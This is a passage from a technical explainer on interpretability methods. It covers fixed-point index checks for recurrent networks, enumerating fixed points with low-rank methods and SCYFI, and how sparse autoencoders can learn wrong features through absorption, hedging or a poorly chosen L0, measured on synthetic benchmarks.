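1. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the length of J tanh(x) + b never exceeds some number B. On a sphere around the origin with a radius larger than B, the term −x outweighs the rest, so F points inward everywhere.
2. Multiply J tanh(x) + b by a number s and reduce s gradually from 1 to 0. F still points inward on the sphere at every stage, so no fixed point can cross it.
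3. Fixed points inside the sphere can merge and disappear, or appear, as s changes. A standard theorem of topology guarantees that the sum of the signs of det F′ over all of them stays the same, where F′ is the Jacobian and det its determinant.
4. When s reaches 0, F is simply −x. The only fixed point is the origin, and the sign of the determinant there is (−1)^N.
5. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs with a positive product, so at a fixed point with u unstable dimensions the sign is (−1)^(N−u). These signs must add up to (−1)^N, and dividing by (−1)^N shows that the sum of (−1)^u is 1.

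A list of fixed points can have the correct sum and still be incomplete. For example, a network with a single unit whose rate of change is −x + 2 tanh(x) has attractors at about 1.915 and −1.915 and an unstable point at 0. Each attractor contributes 1 to the sum and the unstable point contributes −1, so the correct sum is 1. If a search found only the two attractors, the sum would be 2, and a wrong sum proves that the list has an error. But if it found only one attractor, the sum would be 1 even though two of the three fixed points were missing.

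Such cancellations are common because fixed points typically appear in pairs. In the ghost example from the previous section, a pair appears when the constant a becomes negative. One point has an even number of unstable dimensions and the other has an odd number, so a search that misses both still gets the right sum.

Because the sum is +1, the number of fixed points must be odd, so an even count reveals an error before anyone calculates an eigenvalue. The sum also implies that if two or more of a network's fixed points are attractors, the network must have at least one other fixed point that is not an attractor.

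The derivation requires only that tanh is smooth and bounded, so the check also works with other smooth, bounded activation functions. It can fail for ReLU networks, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so F may not point inward far from the origin. For a network with the stepwise update tanh(Wx + b), the researcher should count the real eigenvalues of the update's Jacobian that are greater than 1 instead of the unstable dimensions, because an eigenvalue below −1 also makes a point unstable but doesn't change the sign.

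### The missing points in the 3-bit memory network

Sussillo and Barak published enough detail about their 3-bit memory network to apply this check. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, two had four unstable dimensions, and they describe the rest, which must number 16, as saddles with one unstable dimension. The table compares these counts with those of an ideal 3-bit memory made of three separate copies of the one-unit network above.

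| Unstable dimensions | Contribution of each point | Found by the search | Ideal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −1 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | | −6 | 1 |

The fixed points of the ideal memory are arranged as a cube. The 8 attractors are at the corners, and the 12 saddles between neighbouring memories are on the edges. Each of the 6 faces has a point with two unstable dimensions, and the centre has a point with three. If points with an even number of unstable dimensions count as +1 and the others as −1, the sum is 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1.

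The sum for the trained network is 8 − 16 + 2 = −6, but a complete list would sum to 1. Each missing point can add at most 1, so if all 26 points are genuine and correctly classified, the search missed at least seven fixed points with an even number of unstable dimensions. Misclassification alone can't explain the discrepancy, because 26 is even and a complete list must have an odd number of points. These conclusions assume that the network's activation function is bounded, as tanh is, and that no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue.

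Sussillo and Barak did not make this calculation, which is based on the published counts, and they did not claim that their list was complete. They wanted to explain how the network switches between memories, and the missing points don't undermine that explanation. They tested the explanation directly for one transition by varying the strength of the input pulse. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's state came closer to a saddle, until it passed over to the other memory.

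The search started from states that the network visited while moving between memories. The transitions that Sussillo and Barak plot each change a single bit, so they run along the edges of the cube, where the search found more saddles than the ideal memory has. It found no points with two unstable dimensions, which would lie on the faces. A follow-up search for the missing points could start from the average of the four memories around each face and from the average of all eight.

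One fixed point that may be missing can be identified without a search. The published equation has no constant term, so if the activation function is tanh and there is no input, the rate of change at the origin is exactly zero, which makes the origin a fixed point. The other fixed points come in mirror-image pairs, because reversing the sign of every unit's state reverses the sign of every rate. Under these assumptions, a complete list has an odd number of points, so a list of 26 must be missing either the origin or the mirror image of some point on it.

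### Enumerating every fixed point

For ReLU networks, a researcher can find every fixed point by solving each region's linear equations, as described earlier, instead of searching for minima. Each unit is either on or off, so N units have 2^N on–off patterns, each with its own region. If the solution to a region's equations lies outside that region, the region has no fixed point. If the equations have no unique solution, the region may contain a continuous line of fixed points, which the researcher has to examine separately.

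Searching every region gives a complete list of fixed points, but there are usually far too many regions to search. A network of 128 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show that most of these regions can be skipped if the weight matrix has low rank. A matrix of rank R sends every input into the same R-dimensional subspace. In the networks they study, the state x changes at the rate −x + Jφ(x), where J is the weight matrix and φ is the activation function. At a fixed point, x equals Jφ(x), so every fixed point lies in that subspace, and regions that don't intersect it can't contain any.

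With rank 1, the subspace is a line. Each unit switches on or off at one point along the line, so N units divide it into at most N + 1 regions. With rank 2, the subspace is a plane and each unit switches along a straight line across it. Three lines can divide a plane into at most 7 regions, one fewer than the 8 possible patterns of three units. The gap widens quickly as the number of units grows. In general, the number of regions is at most

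C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For 128 units and rank 2, this is 1 + 128 + 8,128 = 8,257 regions. Finding the regions means solving for up to 8,128 crossing points between pairs of lines. The whole calculation therefore takes about 16,000 sets of two equations, which is easy for a computer.

The number of regions to check rises steeply with rank. For 128 units, rank 5 allows about 276 million regions, which is still feasible to check. Rank 10 allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which would take almost eight years at a million per second. The method therefore suits networks that researchers design to have low rank. Such networks can still be useful, since Pals and colleagues reproduced the statistics of human brain recordings with a rank-3 network of 512 units. But if someone approximates an existing full-rank network with a low-rank one,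 the method finds all the fixed points of the approximation, and the original may have different ones.

### SCYFI's faster search

When there are too many regions to check, a researcher can search among them. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points). It also looks for cycles, in which the network repeats the same sequence of states. To find fixed points, SCYFI picks a region at random and solves that region's linear equations. If the solution lies inside the region, it is a fixed point. Otherwise, the algorithm moves to the region that contains the solution and solves again. After a set number of failed steps, it restarts from another random region.

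This search avoids most of the problems of minimizing speed. It solves the equations exactly, apart from rounding, and checks every solution, so it can't mistake a slow point for a fixed one and its precision is close to perfect. It can still miss fixed points, so its recall is uncertain.

Eisenmann and colleagues show that SCYFI almost surely finds everything if it restarts often enough to begin in every region. With M units, the chance that r random restarts all miss a particular region is (1 − 1/2^M)^r. A network with 20 units has about a million regions, and reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3.1 million restarts. Starting in every region with 95% probability could take nearly 18 million. Checking each region once would take less computation and would be certain to find everything, so this guarantee is of little practical use.

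The researchers also prove that the search is fast in two special cases. Both require the network's weights to be so small that every update brings any two states closer together. Such a network has exactly one fixed point, so the proofs don't show that SCYFI can find all the fixed points of a network that has many. Trained networks also usually fall outside these cases. The proofs require the norms of the network's two weight matrices, which measure how much each can stretch a vector, to add up to less than 1. More than 95% of the 361 trained networks they examined had matrix norms between 1 and 3.

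In their experiments, SCYFI was much faster than these limits suggest. They planted a fixed point at a known position in networks of different sizes and counted how many regions SCYFI visited before finding it. For networks with typical weights, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units, while the total number of regions grows exponentially. The networks generally had other fixed points too, and the experiment did not measure how many of those SCYFI found.

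Pals and colleagues could check whether a search had found every fixed point because their exact method gave them the complete list. They trained a rank-2 network of 60 units to remember an angle and found that it had exactly 17 fixed points. They then ran SCYFI 20 times, and it generally had not found all 17 after using as much computation as the exact method. On a rank-2 network of 128 units, also with 17 fixed points, SCYFI again failed to find them all within the experiment.

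The researchers suspect that SCYFI kept returning to the same few regions from different random starts. If so, more restarts would mostly repeat earlier results, and the search would seem complete while fixed points were still missing. They therefore work out which regions touch the subspace and start only from those. With 128 units, this leaves at most 8,257 regions to choose from instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The method found more of the fixed points in their tests. It is most useful at moderate ranks, where listing the regions is feasible but solving the equations in all of them would take too much computation.

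### When a search finds only one basin

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, a 2026 study of the Continuous Thought Machine, reports no second basin in that model, based on restarts that kept leading to the same place. If 1,000 independent restarts all reach one fixed point, then with 95% confidence any other basins together hold less than about 0.3% of the starting distribution. With 100 restarts, the limit is about 3%. Such a result is evidence that the model will reliably settle in the same state from starting points and inputs like those tested, but another basin could still exist, and someone could reach it by deliberately choosing a starting state that random restarts would almost never produce.

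The study also found that all the fixed points it detected are attracting, but this doesn't show that the search found every fixed point either. In networks where the index sum applies, a single attractor gives the correct total of 1, but so does a single attractor plus an undetected attractor and saddle. To rule out a second basin for a given input, the researchers would have to prove that the update brings every pair of states closer together by at least some fixed factor. That requires a limit on how much the Jacobian can stretch a vector at every state the model could reach, which measurements at the fixed points alone can't provide.

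## Training a feature dictionary, and why its best solution can be wrong

A fixed-point search minimizes a quantity that is zero only at fixed points. Dictionary learning has no such quantity, because nobody can compute how far a learned direction is from a language model's true features. Researchers instead minimize the error in reconstructing the network's activations from a few latents. The dictionary with the lowest error can still contain the wrong features.

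### What an SAE assumes about activations

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions:

a = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here a is the activation, b is a constant offset and each d is a feature direction of length 1. Each coefficient c measures how strongly its feature is present, and most coefficients are zero on any one input. The training data contains only a, so the SAE has to learn both the directions and the coefficients.

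A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the features have to overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. Reading off one feature therefore also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is active.

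### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into latents z, and its decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction â:

z = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes the average of

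|a − â|² + λS + αL_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalizes active latents, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Many SAEs also include L_aux, which brings back dead latents (those that never activate).

In the standard version, σ is ReLU and S is the sum of the latents, known as the L1 penalty. Training has to keep the decoder's directions at a fixed length. Otherwise it could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every direction.

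The L1 penalty also makes latents too small. If one feature is active with coefficient c, the loss (c − z)² + λz is lowest when its latent z is c − λ/2. With c = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent is 0.9. Later variants avoid this by limiting how many latents are active instead of how large they are.

| Variant | Latents that stay active | What sets L0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | All with a positive value before σ | The strength of the penalty on their sum |
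| TopK | The k largest on each input | k, which is the same for every input |
| BatchTopK | The k × B largest across a batch of B inputs | k on average, but inputs can differ |
| JumpReLU | All above a learned threshold | The strength of a penalty on their number |

A Matryoshka SAE can use any of these rules but changes the loss. It arranges the latents in nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512 and the first 2,048, and adds up the losses from reconstructing the activation with each group alone. This encourages the first 128 latents to represent general features, because they have to reconstruct the activation well by themselves.

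### Choosing the width and L0

Before training, the researcher chooses the dictionary's width (its number of latents). In a wider dictionary, one latent often splits into several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Such a split isn't necessarily an error, since both latents are easy to interpret.

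A dictionary for a language model is almost certainly too narrow to give every feature its own latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss features. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces this shortage by recommending 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features.

The researcher also chooses L0, directly through k or indirectly through λ. Researchers usually train SAEs at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and favour the method with the lowest curve. This practice wrongly treats L0 as a trade-off with no correct value.

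### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly using at most k directions at a time. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that it must be the true dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if two conditions hold. The first is that no two different combinations of up to k features produce the same activation. The second is that the data cover every possible set of k features, and k + 1 random examples of each set are enough.

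The case k = 1 shows why. Every activation is then a multiple of one true direction, and the learned dictionary has to reproduce it with one learned direction, so each true direction must lie along a learned one. Two true directions can't lie along the same learned direction, because then they could produce the same activation. If the two dictionaries are the same size, their directions must therefore match one to one.

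For larger k, the theorem requires a huge amount of data. With 50 features and 11 active at a time, there are about 37 billion possible sets of active features, so the theorem would require about 450 billion examples. In practice, far fewer can be enough. In the earlier experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 15 million examples, and the SAE learned every feature when they set L0 correctly.

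*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data and shows that the data need not cover every possible set of active features. The main requirement is that the sets containing a given feature have no other feature in common. For example, 16 features could be arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, with either one row or one column active at a time. Each feature belongs to one row and one column, which share only that feature. With enough examples of each, these 8 of the 1,820 possible sets of four determine the dictionary. The theorem also covers dictionaries chosen to minimize the average number of active directions.

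Many natural features fail this requirement. Every input about a dog is also about an animal, so every set that contains "dog" also contains "animal".

### Whether training can find it

Even if only one dictionary fits the data, an optimizer may not reach it. In *Dictionary Identification* (2009), Gribonval and Schnass studied L1 minimization with as many features as dimensions. They proved that the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if the features are active independently and their directions do not overlap too much. For K features, the number of examples needed grows only as K log K. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends this type of result to dictionaries with more features than dimensions.

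These guarantees are useful only if the optimizer starts close enough to the true dictionary. Gribonval and Schnass also checked for bad local minima with two features in two dimensions. In a typical case with 1,000 examples, the only minima were the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its two features swapped. They hoped to prove that this holds in higher dimensions, but their evidence was experimental and covered only two dimensions.

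An SAE's loss has bad minima, as the earlier example with two latents showed, and Tang and colleagues explain why. Once it is settled which features activate each latent, the loss is convex in the decoder for a given encoder, and convex in the encoder for a given decoder. The full loss is made up of many such regions, and in most of them several features activate the same latent. They prove that every achievable grouping in which features share a latent contains a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. Ten perpendicular features allow 115,974 such groupings.

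Some of these points may not trap a real optimizer, because SAE training changes the encoder and decoder together. The analysis also assumes that at most about one feature is active at a time. The benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 features, each active on 1% of inputs, so about 10 are active at a time and the theory doesn't cover it.

There is some evidence that optimizer error matters in real models too. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that resetting dead latents during training lowered the final loss. They also propose keeping some latents close to directions known in advance, which reduces non-identifiability and modestly improved recovery on their artificial data. For a real model, researchers have to estimate those directions from labelled examples.

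### Overlapping features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that latents can be wrong even when their directions are right. It analyses a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty, in which the encoder and decoder share the same weights. In one example, three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature therefore gets a latent of 0.2 instead of 1.0, and the third is missed entirely. No method could tell from this activation alone which coefficients were the true ones, because 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

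In another example, the encoder causes part of the error. Three features point in directions 120° apart and have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. Coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the encoder has missed a feature that a more thorough search would have kept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in general terms. A single linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of k to read back every combination of k active features. Methods that search for a sparse combination can work with a number that grows roughly in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

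But a more thorough encoder doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs that select latents one at a time, always choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. These SAEs exploited the overlap between features to reconstruct activations better, without learning the true features.

Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact when almost every input activates at most one feature. Language models are unlikely to meet this condition, since even the token "Canada" might activate several features. But the condition matters only when the features' directions overlap. The SAE that learned all 50 features with about 11 active at once could do so because their directions were perpendicular.

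### A wrong dictionary with the best score

The best solution to the training objective can be wrong even when the feature directions don't overlap. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). "Animal" is active on 50% of inputs, and "dog" is active on 20%, always together with "animal". An SAE with two latents has room for both features, and the correct dictionary gives each its own latent.

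Another dictionary fits equally well. Its first latent means "animal without dog", has the direction (1, 0) and takes the value ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two components of the activation. Its second latent means "animal plus dog", has the direction (1, 1)/√2 and takes the value ReLU(√2 a₂).

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Correct latents | Alternative latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
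| No animal | 50% | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Animal, not a dog | 30% | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | 20% | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |
| Average number active (L0) | | | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average sum (L1) | | | 0.7 | 0.58 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the alternative has a lower L0 and a lower L1 (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.58). No dictionary with perfect reconstruction can have a lower value of either. Half of the activations are nonzero and each needs at least one latent, so L0 can't be below 0.5. If all directions have length 1, the latents must add up to at least the length of the activation, so L1 can't be below 0.58. A perfect optimizer would therefore select the wrong dictionary over the correct one.

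Starting from the correct dictionary wouldn't help, because training can move gradually from it to the wrong one. The absorption study by Chanin and colleagues describes such a change, with perfect reconstruction throughout. In this example, the L1 penalty falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.62 halfway and 0.58 at the end, so the training loss falls the whole way.

Other SAE variants have related problems. JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of active latents, which also favours the alternative dictionary. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can represent a dog correctly using the alternative, but not using the true features. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero loss, so the objective no longer favours the wrong one, but it can't identify the true one either (non-identifiability).

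### Absorption in language models

This error is called feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general feature. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of that feature.

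They confirmed this by ablation. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once they had subtracted the "starts with S" direction from it.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Absorption can be partial. In an artificial dataset where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

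Absorption is a serious problem for anyone using a latent as a detector. For example, a latent that seems to track deception could miss one kind of deception, and examining its strongest activations would not reveal this.

Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as a partial minimum in which training gets stuck. Restarts or resetting latents might fix absorption if this were the only cause. However, their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, which in the animal example gives the absorbed dictionary a lower training loss than the correct one. Both explanations may apply in practice.

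### Hedging between correlated features

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more of another flaw, called hedging. Suppose the SAE for "animal" and "dog" has only one latent and no offsets. If the latent represents "animal" correctly, it reconstructs (1, 0) for every animal, and the average squared error is 0.2. If its direction is instead (2, 1)/√5, two parts "animal" to one part "dog", the error is 0.1, the lowest possible. The best single latent is therefore a mixture that represents neither feature correctly.

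In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for similar pairs of features and found a single minimum, at a mixture of the features. Restarts would not help because there was no other minimum to find. A stronger L1 penalty didn't move the minimum.

Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one can pick up some of the other, although a strong enough L1 penalty sometimes prevents this. If they tend to occur apart, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty does not help.

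To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If a new latent took over a feature that an old latent had partly represented, the old latent's direction should change. They compared this change with the change expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

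Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. In the animal example, if the first latent has to reconstruct activations on its own, "animal without dog" leaves an error of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for "animal". This discourages absorption, but the mixed direction leaves even less error, which encourages hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial dataset with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made absorption and hedging roughly cancel out. A similar adjustment improved several measures on Gemma, but Chanin and colleagues also show that a single weight can't always correct every latent.

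### Setting L0 too low or too high

An L0 that is too low causes similar mixing even when there are enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created five features, with an average of two active at a time, and made the fifth more likely to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the fifth. When they reversed the correlations, those latents picked up a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

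Setting L0 too high also mixes features. In the experiment with 50 features, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5, which was too low.

Whether L0 starts too high or too low also matters. When the researchers started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to the true value of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. The low L0 had made the objective favor incorrect latents, and the SAE appears to have stayed stuck in a local minimum after the objective was corrected. Starting too high and lowering L0 is therefore safer.

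Researchers can't find the correct L0 by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary has a higher error than one that mixes features, as in the earlier experiment, so they would reject it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents' directions. Mixing features makes these directions more alike, and in their artificial data the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, small groups of latents were also best at identifying known concepts at the L0 this method selected. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

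This measure is useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations, but a low value does not prove that the features are correct. In the animal example, the similarity is lower for the correct dictionary (0) than for the absorbed one (0.71) because the true features are perpendicular. But in a real model, the directions for "dog" and "animal" might be close together, and a correct dictionary would then have similar latents too.

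## Measuring dictionary recovery where the true features are known

Researchers can measure a dictionary's error rate on artificial activations because they planted the features themselves. The result depends on how they generate the activations and how they match latents to features.

### Building a synthetic test

A synthetic test has five steps:

1. Choose the feature directions, usually random vectors of length 1.
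2. Choose how often each feature is active and which features tend to occur together.
3. For each example, pick the active features at random, give each a strength, and add up their directions in proportion to those strengths.
4. Train an SAE on these sums without giving it the directions or the strengths.
5. Match the latents to the features and score the matches.

Tests differ most in the second step. Korznikov and colleagues activate every feature independently. *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, imitates more of the structure that real features probably have. It arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child, so "dog" would require "animal" and exclude "bird". Some features are also more likely to occur together, and some are far more frequent than others.

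### Matching latents to features

Latents come in no particular order, so a researcher has to match them to features before scoring recovery. The matching rule affects the score. Suppose there are three features along the three axes of a space, and an SAE learns latents A = (0.8, 0.6, 0), B = (0, 0, 1) and C = (0, 0.28, 0.96). The table gives each latent's cosine similarity to each feature.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Latent's best match |
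|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent C | 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Feature's best match | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | |

Averaging each latent's best match gives a high score, 0.92, even though B and C both represent feature 3 and no latent represents feature 2 well. Averaging each feature's best match gives 0.80, but this counts latent A twice, for features 1 and 2. If each latent can match only one feature, the best pairing is A with 1, B with 3 and C with 2, and the average is (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.28)/3, or 0.69.

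Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the one-to-one rule. Their score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average absolute cosine similarity under the best such pairing, which they find with the Hungarian algorithm. Korznikov and colleagues instead count a feature as recovered if any latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so one latent could in principle count for two overlapping features.

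### Checking when a latent activates

A latent can point in the right direction and still activate at the wrong times. To test for this, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. The formulas are the same as before, but they are applied to inputs for one latent instead of features across the dictionary.

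For example, suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs, and its latent activates on 90 of those and on 60 others. Its precision is 60% (90 of 150) and its recall is 90% (90 of 100). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which gives 0.72. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because most features are rare. A detector that never activates is 99.9% accurate for a feature that occurs once in 1,000 inputs.

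*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a latent can match a feature's direction but fail to activate for that feature. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every feature had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but 2 of the 22 latents never activated when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of the 22 never did. One cause is that networks can store two features in opposite directions. A latent aligned with one of those directions has an absolute cosine similarity of 1 with both features, but activates for only one.

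MCC and F1 can also favour different settings. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and found that MCC stays high as L0 rises, but F1 peaks and then falls on most architectures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that making each feature's strength more variable raised MCC and lowered F1 for every kind of SAE they tested.

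### Recovering 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

In Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment, all the features were equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3, even though it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. They suggest that TopK leaves training less room to find alternative solutions because it limits the number of active features in every example, not just on average. TopK recovered more features even though its limit matches the data less well, since only about 9% of examples have exactly 20 active features.

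In the second experiment, described at the start, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7–9%. The most common features could occur on about one example in 16, and the rarest on about one in 316,000. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common, although the Matryoshka SAE found some of medium frequency and missed some of the most common.

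Missing so many features lowers explained variance so little because some features are far more common than others. Under this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest half account for about 0.7%. Since the features are about equally strong when active, an SAE could miss the entire rarest half and lose only about one percentage point of explained variance. If real features have a similar distribution, an SAE is likely to miss features for unusual things, such as sabotage.

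### Results on SynthSAEBench

If each latent represents one feature, an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents can represent at most 25% of the benchmark's 16,384 features. Missing the other 75% does not lower its MCC or F1. Chanin confirms this with an ideal SAE, which has the exact directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features and scores 1 on both measures.

In the original study, the best trained SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared them with supervised probes, simple classifiers trained on labels showing when each feature is active. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features well, and the SAEs did not use all of it. But the labels gave the probes an advantage, since nobody has such labels when searching for unknown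 features.

SAEs have since closed this gap. Chanin's post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, ran many experiments on the benchmark with occasional suggestions. Claude raised the best F1 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that makes a first estimate of the latents, then corrects the estimate using what the reconstruction still lacks. A commenter on the post reports an F1 of 0.989 using a different method that other Claude agents found.

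MCC may not be able to rise much further at this width. Chanin gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the features' true activations and trained only its directions, and its MCC was still about 0.87. Hedging can produce this result even when a latent activates at exactly the right times. In the earlier example, 40% of animals are dogs. If only "animal" has a latent, the direction that best reconstructs animals is "animal" plus 0.4 of "dog", which has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true "animal" direction.

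### Good reconstruction with wrong features

In Bal's toy network, reconstruction and recovery moved in opposite directions. This matters because researchers who train SAEs on real models can't measure recovery, and it would be useful to predict it from reconstruction, which they can measure. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs with 128 latents, averaged over three runs.

| Latents active per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
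|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The SAE that recovered every feature had a reconstruction error 34 times larger than the one that recovered the fewest. Fewer than two features were active on an average input, so even 4 latents were more than enough. The extra latents improved the reconstruction by combining directions that were not features.

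In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a more extreme form of the same problem. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions and at most about 8 active at a time. Their squared reconstruction errors were at most about a thousandth of the activations' average squared length. Yet even the best setting recovered only 3.6% of the features at a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.95. The median feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting.

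The number of active latents helps explain this. Counting even very small activations, these SAEs used between 75 and 123 latents on an average input. Any 64 linearly independent directions can be combined to produce any point in a 64-dimensional space, so reconstructing the activations with that many latents doesn't require finding the true features. In one setting, Plascencia also doubled the training time and, separately, switched to the usual small-batch training. Neither helped, so insufficient training is an unlikely cause in that setting.

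Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction on *SynthSAEBench* but low MCC and F1. A test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggests that these SAEs exploit overlap between features. When they reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, while the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better but had lower MCC and F1 than before. Claude's encoder had a similar weakness. With more than three rounds of correction, it explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

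The SAE with the best reconstruction sometimes also has the best recovery. This was true of TopK when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four kinds of SAE on *SynthSAEBench*. But a researcher who can measure only reconstruction can't tell whether better reconstruction means better recovery.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

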